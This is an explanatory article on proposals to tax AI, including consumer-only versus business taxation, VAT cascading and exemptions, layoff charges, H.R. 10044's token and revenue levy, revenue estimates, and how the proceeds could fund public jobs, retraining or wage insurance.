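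The same use of AI can help students and displace workers. Suppose a tutoring company has ten tutors, each earning $50,000, and 300 students who each pay $2,000 a year. It switches to an AI tutor that costs $100 per student, cuts its price to $400 and attracts 1,500 students. Its revenue is still $600,000 and 1,200 more students get tutoring, but the ten tutors lose their jobs.

A 10% tax on the AI would come to $15,000, or $10 per student. In principle, Congress could reduce the bill to $3,000 by taxing only the AI used by the 300 students who would otherwise have had a human tutor, but after a few years nobody could identify those students.

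### Taxing only consumers

Korinek and Lockwood would avoid these distinctions by taxing AI services that consumers buy and exempting business purchases. A consumer chatbot would be taxable, but AI used in manufacturing or research wouldn't be. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same rule. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

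One reason for the rule is production efficiency. Another is that taxes on business purchases can pile up along a supply chain, which economists call cascading. Suppose an AI company sells $40,000 of tokens to a software firm, which adds $60,000 of its own work and sells the result to consumers as an AI tutor. Assume a 10% tax applies to both sales and each seller passes it on in full.

| | Tax on both sales | Tax on the final sale only |
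|---|---|---|
| Software firm pays for tokens | $44,000 | $40,000 |
| Software firm's price before tax | $104,000 | $100,000 |
| Tax on the final sale | $10,400 | $10,000 |
| Consumers pay | $114,400 | $110,000 |
| Total tax | $14,400 | $10,000 |

Consumers pay $14,400 in tax on $100,000 of work, or 14.4%, even though the rate is 10%. Of the extra $4,400, $4,000 is tax on the tokens and $400 is tax on that tax. A company that built both the model and the tutor would make only one sale and owe $10,000. This cascading gives companies a reason to merge or do everything themselves, as the IMF points out in its guidance on value-added taxes (VAT).

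A VAT prevents this by letting businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy. The software firm would pay $4,000 in tax on the tokens, collect $10,000 in tax from its customers, and send the government the $6,000 difference. IFS, a British research institute, gives an example in which a farmer, a miller, a baker and a retailer together add $500 of value in producing and selling bread. At a 20% rate, they pay $100 in VAT. If none of them could reclaim anything and each passed on the tax, the total tax would be $264.

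The consumer-only rule makes sense for raising money, but it conflicts with Gates's aim of slowing the replacement of workers, because it is mostly companies that replace them. The 40-person call center that switched to AI costing $60,000 a year would owe nothing, while a student paying $20 a month for a chatbot would owe $2 of tax each month at a 10% rate.

Of the four hard cases, the rule would exempt the hospital, the drug firm and the bank. It would tax only the tutoring company's sales to families, adding $40 a year to the price of an AI tutor and nothing to the price of a human one. That might save a few tutors' jobs, but it would do so by making a cheap form of education more expensive.

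Irwin and colleagues don't resolve this conflict. They present the token tax as a kind of robot tax and say robot taxes remove a company's tax incentive to choose AI over people. That incentive remains if business use is exempt.

In their technical paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) accept that there can be a case for taxing business use. When helping displaced workers through taxes and benefits is costly, a tax on technology that replaces people can encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. They say the same reasoning applies to token taxes, but that the tax no longer has this effect once AI has made most human labor worth very little. Faivre and Cen discuss taxing companies' AI use because that use displaces workers.

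Congress could tax business use and avoid cascading by charging the tax only once, when the AI company sells the tokens. In the example, that would raise $4,000, and consumers would pay $104,000. The tax would still make production less efficient, but it would at least apply when a company replaces its staff.

### What VAT exemptions have done

Korinek and Lockwood suggest building the token tax into existing VAT systems. That could leave medicine and education bearing the tax, because many countries exempt basic health care and schooling from VAT. An exempt hospital charges its patients no VAT, but it also can't reclaim the VAT on what it buys. It therefore couldn't reclaim the token tax on its AI, whereas a law firm could. To spare the hospital, the government would have to give it a zero rate, so that it charges no VAT but can still reclaim what it pays.

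In *VAT Exemptions, Embedded Tax, and Unintended Consequences* (2025), Chandler, Thomas and Tremblay modeled exemptions in 29 European countries. They found that the exemptions target help poorly and affect prices unpredictably, because unreclaimed tax is hidden in the prices of other goods and services. They would keep exemptions only for practical reasons, such as sparing small businesses the cost of complying.

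Exemptions also tend to spread. According to the IMF, exempt industries want their suppliers to be exempt too, and other industries then lobby for the same treatment. If Congress exempted hospitals from the token tax, the companies that make their billing software would probably ask for an exemption too. The IMF advises against exempting private health care and education, since taxing them can help pay for public services.

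Hospitals and schools have also tried to get around the rules. The European Court of Justice's *The Sixth VAT Directive Does Not Grant a Taxable Person Any Right* (2006) summarizes three British cases. The University of Huddersfield and the bank Halifax were mostly exempt, so they could reclaim little of the VAT on their building work. Each set up a series of transactions through other organizations to reclaim all of it. The court ruled that businesses can't reclaim VAT if a scheme's essential aim is a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law.

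In the third case, the private hospital company BUPA paid in advance for drugs and prostheses before a less favorable tax rule took effect. The court held that such payments don't secure the earlier tax treatment if the buyer can still change what it is buying. A hospital group could try something similar by buying years of AI credits before a token tax begins. Congress could prevent this by charging the tax when the model processes the tokens rather than when the customer pays.

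A grant would be simpler than an exemption because the tax office wouldn't need to read prompts to decide which uses qualify. If a hospital spends $1 million a year on AI, a 10% tax costs it $100,000, and the government could give it a fixed grant of $100,000. The grant would offset the tax, but each additional use of AI would still cost the hospital 10% more, including any that replaced a billing clerk.

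The grant wouldn't fully protect beneficial uses, since a 10% tax would also make AI that reads medical scans cost 10% more. But Anthropic's preliminary estimate is that such a tax would reduce AI use by only about 3%, so an exemption for medicine hardly seems worth the trouble at low tax rates. It would matter much more at high rates, but companies would also have more reason to abuse it.

### Charging for layoffs

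Congress could instead charge companies for layoffs rather than tax their AI use. US unemployment insurance already does this to some extent. States fund it mainly with a payroll tax on employers, and under a system called experience rating, an employer's tax rate usually rises in later years when workers it laid off claim benefits.

The increase is usually too small to discourage automation. California's rates run from 1.5% to 6.2% of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, or $105 to $434 per worker. If a company with 100 employees replaced 40 of them and moved from the lowest rate to the highest, it would pay $329 more for each of the remaining 60, or $19,740 a year. If the AI cost $5,000 a year per job, the company would still save almost $2 million a year. A company that replaced all its workers would pay no tax, because it would have no payroll.

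Nonprofit employers, including many hospitals, can choose to repay the state for their former workers' unemployment benefits instead of paying unemployment tax. In California, that could cost a hospital $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700, for each billing clerk it lays off. A 5% token tax on an AI system that costs $5,000 a year would come to $1,250 over five years. The layoff charge also wouldn't raise the cost of using AI to read scans.

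Irwin and colleagues list a tax on layoffs caused by automation among existing proposals but rate it as hard to audit. Unemployment insurance avoids this problem by charging for layoffs whether or not a machine caused them, but a factory that lays off workers after losing its biggest customer then pays as if it had automated.

Experience rating seems to change what employers do, though not always for the better. Economists Patricia Anderson and Bruce Meyer studied Washington State, which switched from a single tax rate to experience rating in the mid-1980s. Claims for benefits fell, but the state also denied more of them, probably because employers had more reason to contest claims. Some US companies avoided high rates by moving their workers to a new or newly bought company with a better record. A 2004 federal law required states to ban this practice, known as SUTA dumping.

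France had a stronger version, the Delalande tax, which employers paid when they laid off someone aged 50 or over. After a 1992 reform, employers no longer owed it for workers hired after they turned 50. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Béatrice Sédillot found that unemployed people over 50 then became more likely to find work, compared with those just under 50. The tax had apparently made employers reluctant to hire the people it was meant to protect. Its effect on layoffs was unclear, and France later abolished it.

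A similar charge for AI could make companies even less willing to hire young people. It also wouldn't cover the junior chemists the drug firm never hired.

The tax rate in H.R. 10044 depends on national unemployment, so a company that lays off half its staff faces the same rate as one that is hiring. The bill therefore doesn't charge companies for their own layoffs, though Representative Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor, says it will tax certain uses of AI "especially when they lead to job cuts," according to Thomson Reuters.

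In a blog post, ranbeer proposes a lower token tax for companies that spend a larger share of their revenue on wages. The tax office already has both figures, and the rule could cover jobs that companies never create. But it would favor companies that need a lot of labor for reasons unrelated to AI. A drug firm with a few hundred scientists and billions in sales would pay a high rate on the tokens it uses for research, even if it had never replaced a worker with AI.

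## How much money the taxes would raise and who would get it

A 3% tax on AI revenue would probably raise about $6 billion a year today. The federal payroll tax raises that much in little more than a day. The 3% rate appears in H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would spend most of the money on creating jobs.

### What H.R. 10044 would do

Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the bill on August 6, 2026, with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. According to the bill's official record, it went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. A third co-sponsor, Ro Khanna, joined two weeks later. The House hasn't voted on the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

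In *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, Leddy reports the view of Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC that the proposal's prospects depend partly on Republicans, who have said little about taxing AI. Voters seem more interested. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big tech companies.

The bill would tax companies that develop large AI models, modify them or sell access to them. Each year, a company would pay 2% of the market value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is higher.

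| Company | 2% of token value | 3% of AI revenue | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells $100 million of tokens at market price | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Does the same, and gives away tokens worth another $100 million | $4 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Uses tokens worth $100 million in its own products and sells none | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

Because the revenue rate is higher, the token calculation matters only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue. This could happen if the company has many free users or runs its model mainly inside its own products, but not if it sells all its tokens at market price.

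Whether the bill would cover free and in-house use depends on which tokens count. PRIA describes the base as tokens processed, which would include both uses. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes it as tokens that companies sell, which would exclude them. If only sold tokens count, the token calculation would hardly ever matter.

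In TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, an excerpt from a New York Times interview, Casar gives a different reason for the two calculations. He says taxing the higher amount keeps companies from gaming the system by redefining a token. But the bill taxes the value of tokens, so redefining them would achieve little. If a company halved its token count and doubled its price per token, the value would stay the same.

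Companies would have more to gain from disputing the market value of tokens that nobody buys. The same tokens are worth 100 times as much at GPT-6 Astra's price as at GPT-6 Luna's, and a company with an in-house model would naturally compare it to the cheaper one. The bill guards against a similar trick on the revenue side by counting some deals between related companies, so a developer couldn't simply sell to its own affiliate at a nominal price.

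Open-weight models need a separate rule, because their developers may earn nothing from them. The bill would charge the company that deploys the model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A tax inspector would have to work out why the company's payroll had shrunk, which is also why an exemption based on displacement is so hard to run. The charge would also be small. If the 40-person call center switched to an open-weight model and its tokens were worth $60,000 a year, it would presumably owe 2% of that, or $1,200, which is $30 for each lost job.

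The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. Its starting rates apply while the U-4 unemployment rate is at or below 5%, and both rates rise by formula above that. U-4 includes everyone in the ordinary unemployment rate, plus people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. Ordinary unemployment was 4.0% in November, so the starting rates would probably apply today.

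Casar argues that a tax on AI will grow as unemployment grows, which ties "the solution to the problem." But unemployment can rise for reasons other than AI. It reached nearly 15% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and this bill would have raised the tax on AI then too, unless the Treasury had used its power to suspend the tax in a national emergency. Unemployment could also stay low while AI harmed workers, since a graduate who settles for a worse job still counts as employed.

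### How much each tax would raise

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested the same 3% rate. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he said the government could have the money "redistributed in some way." He called this a reasonable solution, though it was against his economic interest.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing, so a 3% levy would have cost it $510 million. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. If it had absorbed the whole levy, the loss would have nearly doubled.

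At that pace, Anthropic would sell $68 billion of AI services a year and owe about $2 billion. If the whole industry sells three times as much, or $204 billion, the levy would raise $6.1 billion. The multiple is a guess, and the estimate could be too high because some of these sales are to foreign customers, which a US tax might not cover. The estimate could also soon be out of date, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier.

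Mark Cuban estimated that his tax on tokens would raise $10 billion a year. At his maximum rate, that would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year. If customers bought them all at GPT-6 Astra's input price, they would pay $200 billion before tax, and the tax would add 5%. At GPT-6 Luna's price, they would pay $2 billion before tax and $10 billion in tax, and many of them would surely stop buying. So his estimate is plausible only if expensive models process a large share of the tokens.

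A tax on buying robots would raise far less. American companies install perhaps 40,000 industrial robots a year. At the South Korean average price of $22,000, a 10% tax would bring in $88 million. Installation and programming can cost more than the robot itself, and humanoids and driverless trucks would add to the total, but even five times that revenue would be only $440 million. Gates's later idea of charging FICA on a machine's work would raise more, because owners would pay every year on every robot they had.

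For comparison, Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centers use. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters. The last column of the table shows how long the payroll tax, at $1.83 trillion a year, takes to raise the same amount.

| Tax | Assumption | Revenue per year | Time for payroll tax to match it |
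|---|---|---|---|
| 3% levy on Anthropic alone | $68 billion of sales | $2.0 billion | 10 hours |
| 3% levy on the whole industry | $204 billion of sales | $6.1 billion | 29 hours |
| Cuban's token tax | His estimate | $10 billion | 2 days |
| Data center electricity tax | Salinas's estimate | $1.76 billion | 8 hours |
| 10% tax on buying robots | 40,000 robots at $22,000 | $88 million | 25 minutes |
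| Both halves of FICA on every robot | 400,000 robots, each counted as one $50,000 worker | $3.1 billion | 15 hours |

Gates also wants the tax to make up for lost income tax. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, puts taxes on labor at two-thirds of federal revenue, slightly below the share calculated earlier. Even at that lower share, a 1% fall in taxes on labor would cost the government about $37 billion a year, six times what the industry levy would raise. Annual AI sales would have to reach $1.2 trillion for the levy to cover that loss.

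Growth in AI sales alone may not make up for the tax revenue lost when AI replaces workers, because AI is so much cheaper than the people it replaces. When a $5,000 AI system takes over a $50,000 job, a 3% levy on the system's price raises $150, about 1% of the $12,650 in income and payroll tax the government had collected on the job.

Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who supports Casar's bill, sees the tax as a kind of insurance. She says in his office's announcement that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs, but that the country will need a plan if it does. That is a good reason to set up a way to collect the tax now, but it doesn't show that the tax would raise enough if those jobs disappeared.

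### Slowing AI or raising money

Gordon and Patel argue that a tax on AI can't achieve both of its supporters' goals, slowing AI down and raising a lot of money. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. Which outcome a tax produces depends on how strongly customers respond to price. The table uses the two estimates of that response given earlier, Anthropic's preliminary 0.29 and the 1.1 that researchers measured for individual providers. It assumes that customers pay the whole tax and respond to price the same way at every tax rate.

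| Tax rate | Fall in AI use (weak response, 0.29) | Revenue per $1 billion of current sales | Fall in AI use (strong response, 1.1) | Revenue per $1 billion of current sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | $30 million | 3% | $29 million |
| 10% | 3% | $97 million | 10% | $90 million |
| 100% | 18% | $818 million | 53% | $467 million |

Even a 100% tax mainly raises money if AI use responds weakly to it, but if the response is strong, the tax halves AI use and raises much less. In either case, revenue and the reduction in AI use both grow with the rate, so the two goals conflict less than Gordon and Patel suggest. A government could achieve some of both with a high rate if it accepted much larger efficiency losses.

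The conflict is sharper for a single job. If a company replaces a worker with a $5,000 AI system, a 5% tax raises $250 and the job is gone. If the AI would cost $52,000, the same tax makes the company keep the worker, so the government collects nothing on the AI but keeps collecting $12,650 a year on the worker's job. If the worker would otherwise have stayed unemployed, the Treasury gains far more from the saved job than the $2,600 it would have raised by taxing the AI. Gordon and Patel leave out this gain. It would matter a great deal if there were many jobs where AI cost about as much as the worker, but there will be fewer of those as AI gets cheaper.

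Casar's office says the bill would also save jobs by helping to cancel the tax advantage of automation. On a $50,000 AI bill, the 3% levy costs $1,500, or $1,185 after the company deducts it. That closes about two-fifths of the $3,022 tax gap between the worker and the AI. The claim is fair, but the tax gap matters only for jobs where the worker and the AI cost about the same.

Gordon and Patel find related problems in other AI taxes. A tax on computing power discourages the training that makes models better, and it raises less revenue as training becomes more efficient. A tax on windfall profits wouldn't discourage investment, because a true windfall is profit beyond what investors needed to go ahead. But such profits are hard to capture under the current tax system, and significant revenue may be years away.

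### The case for taxing revenue

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* argues for taxing AI companies' revenue rather than their tokens. In it, Wossnig simulates 2,000 households in a country where robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges well above its costs. The local business deducts that charge as a license fee, so the extra profit goes abroad and the country collects no corporate tax on it. In the long run, that profit equals about 13% of the country's output.

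| Tax in the model | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% on license fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because a robot has to be where the work is. But many companies can build similar machines, so competition keeps the profit on them low. The large profits come from the AI model, and the revenue tax takes part of those. This leaves the AI company with less money to buy local businesses, so foreign ownership falls.

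The comparison doesn't include a token tax. Wossnig argues against it instead, saying that a token is a provider's internal accounting unit and doesn't track the provider's profit. This is a strong objection to a fixed charge per token, but not to a tax set as a percentage of the price.

The model also allows the AI company to respond by offering less. Each increase in the tax rate, up to 40%, raises more money, but output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. Wossnig caps the damage the tax can do in any one period, so the model doesn't rule out that a high enough rate would reduce revenue. If the company can also book its profits in a low-tax country, revenue from his full set of taxes drops from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

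These percentages don't apply to the United States today. A 10% tax raises 3.7% of output only if its base is 37% of output, and AI sales of $204 billion are less than 1% of the American economy. (Wossnig defines AI revenue differently from sales, as the value AI adds plus the extra profit.) Wossnig also assumes the size of that profit, and acknowledges that the leading AI companies were losing money when he wrote.

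More importantly, he proposes the revenue tax for countries that import AI. When he assumes that the AI has a domestic owner, as in the American case, the profit stays in the country, which can tax it through ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains. A special tax on AI companies is also riskier in that case, because it may drive them abroad. For the United States, the paper supports Gordon and Patel's position better than Casar's.

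### Jobs for displaced workers

H.R. 10044 concentrates on one of the groups Gates wants to help, people who lose their jobs. It would put all of the tax revenue into a fund for a new Work Protection Administration. States, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits would compete for grants to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage like that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

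If each job costs $60,000 a year in pay, benefits and supplies, $6.1 billion would fund about 100,000 jobs. A million jobs would cost $60 billion, which would require a 29% tax on the AI revenue assumed here, almost ten times the starting rate.

Casar prefers jobs to cash because he thinks Americans want to contribute, and he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic." He compares relying on job training to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic."

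Studies have mostly found that public jobs do little to move people into ordinary work. In 2018, economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programs and found that public jobs had little effect, and sometimes a negative one, on whether participants found work afterward. In the 1970s, an American trial called the National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to people who had great trouble finding work. It raised the later earnings of women on welfare but did little for former prisoners and young people who had dropped out of school.

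A public job may still be worth having while it lasts. From 2020, the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly chose who would start first and compared that group with those still waiting. The first group had higher incomes, felt more secure and had more social contact. Only about 60 people took part, so the trial shows how a guaranteed job can affect the person who has it, but very little about how a national program would run.

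H.R. 10044 gives priority to permanent jobs, which, given this evidence, makes more sense than using public work as a stepping stone. But the bill's tax rates fall when unemployment falls, so a city that used a grant to hire permanent child care workers could lose the money as soon as the labor market recovered.

### Retraining

Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training under the main federal job training law. The research company Mathematica tested an earlier version of that program with about 36,000 job seekers in 28 areas. Some got only basic help, such as job listings. Others also got one-on-one help from counselors, and a third group could get money for training as well. The counselors' help raised earnings over the next two and a half years, but access to training money didn't raise them further. Many people in the other groups found training elsewhere, which makes the effect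 harder to detect, and two and a half years may be too short for a long course to raise earnings.

Programs that train people for particular jobs with local employers, in fields such as health care and information technology, get better results. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of four such programs in 2022 and found that participants earned 14% to 39% more in the year after training. The programs screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so a program open to everyone would probably raise earnings by less. AI may also be reducing the number of entry-level technology jobs, which some of these programs train people for.

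The closest evidence on displaced workers is Benjamin Hyman's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program that includes long training courses and extended unemployment benefits. Government investigators decide whether a group of laid-off workers qualifies, and some approve far more cases than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. By the end of the decade, however, they earned no more per year than the others, perhaps because their new skills had gone out of date. If AI changes jobs faster than trade did, the gains could fade sooner.

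These results partly support Gates's doubts about retraining. It works for some people in some fields, but spending most of the money on it would be risky.

### Lost hours, lost pay and hard-hit towns

Wage insurance is the best fit for people who end up in lower-paid jobs. In the study of older American workers described earlier, those who qualified also earned more over the following years, mainly because they spent less time unemployed. The researchers concluded that the program paid for itself. A Canadian trial in the 1990s offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a new full-time job within 26 weeks, but full-time employment rose by only a few percentage points, and the effect soon faded.

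If wage insurance paid $15,000 over two years to each worker who moved from a $50,000 job to a $35,000 one, $6.1 billion would cover about 400,000 people. The same money would fund 100,000 public jobs for one year. Wage insurance is much cheaper per person, but it doesn't help if there are no jobs to move to, which is the situation Casar is preparing for.

Governments can pay part of the lost wages of people who keep their jobs but work fewer hours. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that an Italian program that did this saved jobs during the recession that began in 2008. But when demand for a company's workers had fallen permanently, the program mostly kept people from moving to stronger companies. Hours lost to AI are unlikely to come back, so such payments seem a poor use of the tax revenue. H.R. 10044 would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study AI's effects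 on pay, hours and temporary work as well as job losses.

Hard-hit places are the most difficult to help. H.R. 10044 would make them compete for grants, and a town that has just lost its main employer may have few staff to write an application. Helping workers can also speed up a town's decline. Hyman found that in the hardest-hit regions, workers who got trade assistance were more likely to move to places with better jobs. The move is probably good for the workers, but it leaves fewer customers and taxpayers behind.

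A rival bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona relies more on unemployment benefits. It would replace at least 75% of a laid-off worker's wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Someone who earned $50,000 a year would get at least $18,750 over that period, compared with at most $11,700 in California today. Kelly would pay for this with taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' excess profits, but his office hasn't said how much they would raise.

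His bill would provide money before the taxes came in by starting the fund with $30 billion from the Treasury, which the fund would repay later. That $30 billion is nearly five years' revenue from a 3% levy on $204 billion of sales. Gates wants aid programs to be ready before the need becomes acute, and a tax that grows only as AI spreads can't pay for that by itself.

### Taxing capital more broadly

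Gordon and Patel would rather raise taxes on capital income in general, since they expect most of AI's gains to go to owners of capital. They worry that a narrow AI tax would create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had dealt with the debt.

Corporate tax raises $404 billion a year at a rate of 21%, so raising the rate to 22% would bring in about $19 billion more before companies adjust, about three times as much as the AI levy. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, twelve times the levy's yield. Amazon paid an effective rate of 1.4%, and Microsoft 2.4%.

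Casar replies that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. That matters if the tax is meant to discourage automation, but much less if it is meant to pay for a safety net, because displaced workers can use the money wherever it comes from. A better argument for the levy is that a tax on revenue would collect money now from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which, as Ramzanali points out, aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

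AI companies' shareholders may be getting very rich. At the top federal capital gains rate of 23.8%, the tax on a $1 billion gain would be $238 million, about as much as a 3% levy would raise from nearly $8 billion of AI sales. But an investor can avoid the capital gains tax by holding the shares until she dies.

Wamhoff and colleagues describe several ways to tax such gains. Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax would tax each year's rise in the value of publicly traded shares. Congress could also tax high earners' capital gains at the same rates as wages, and limit the exemption at death. They concede that these reforms face technical and legal challenges, so they want stronger corporate taxes as a backup, including a minimum tax on profits that companies report in tax havens.

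The most radical alternative is U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion and pay every American around $1,000 in its first year.
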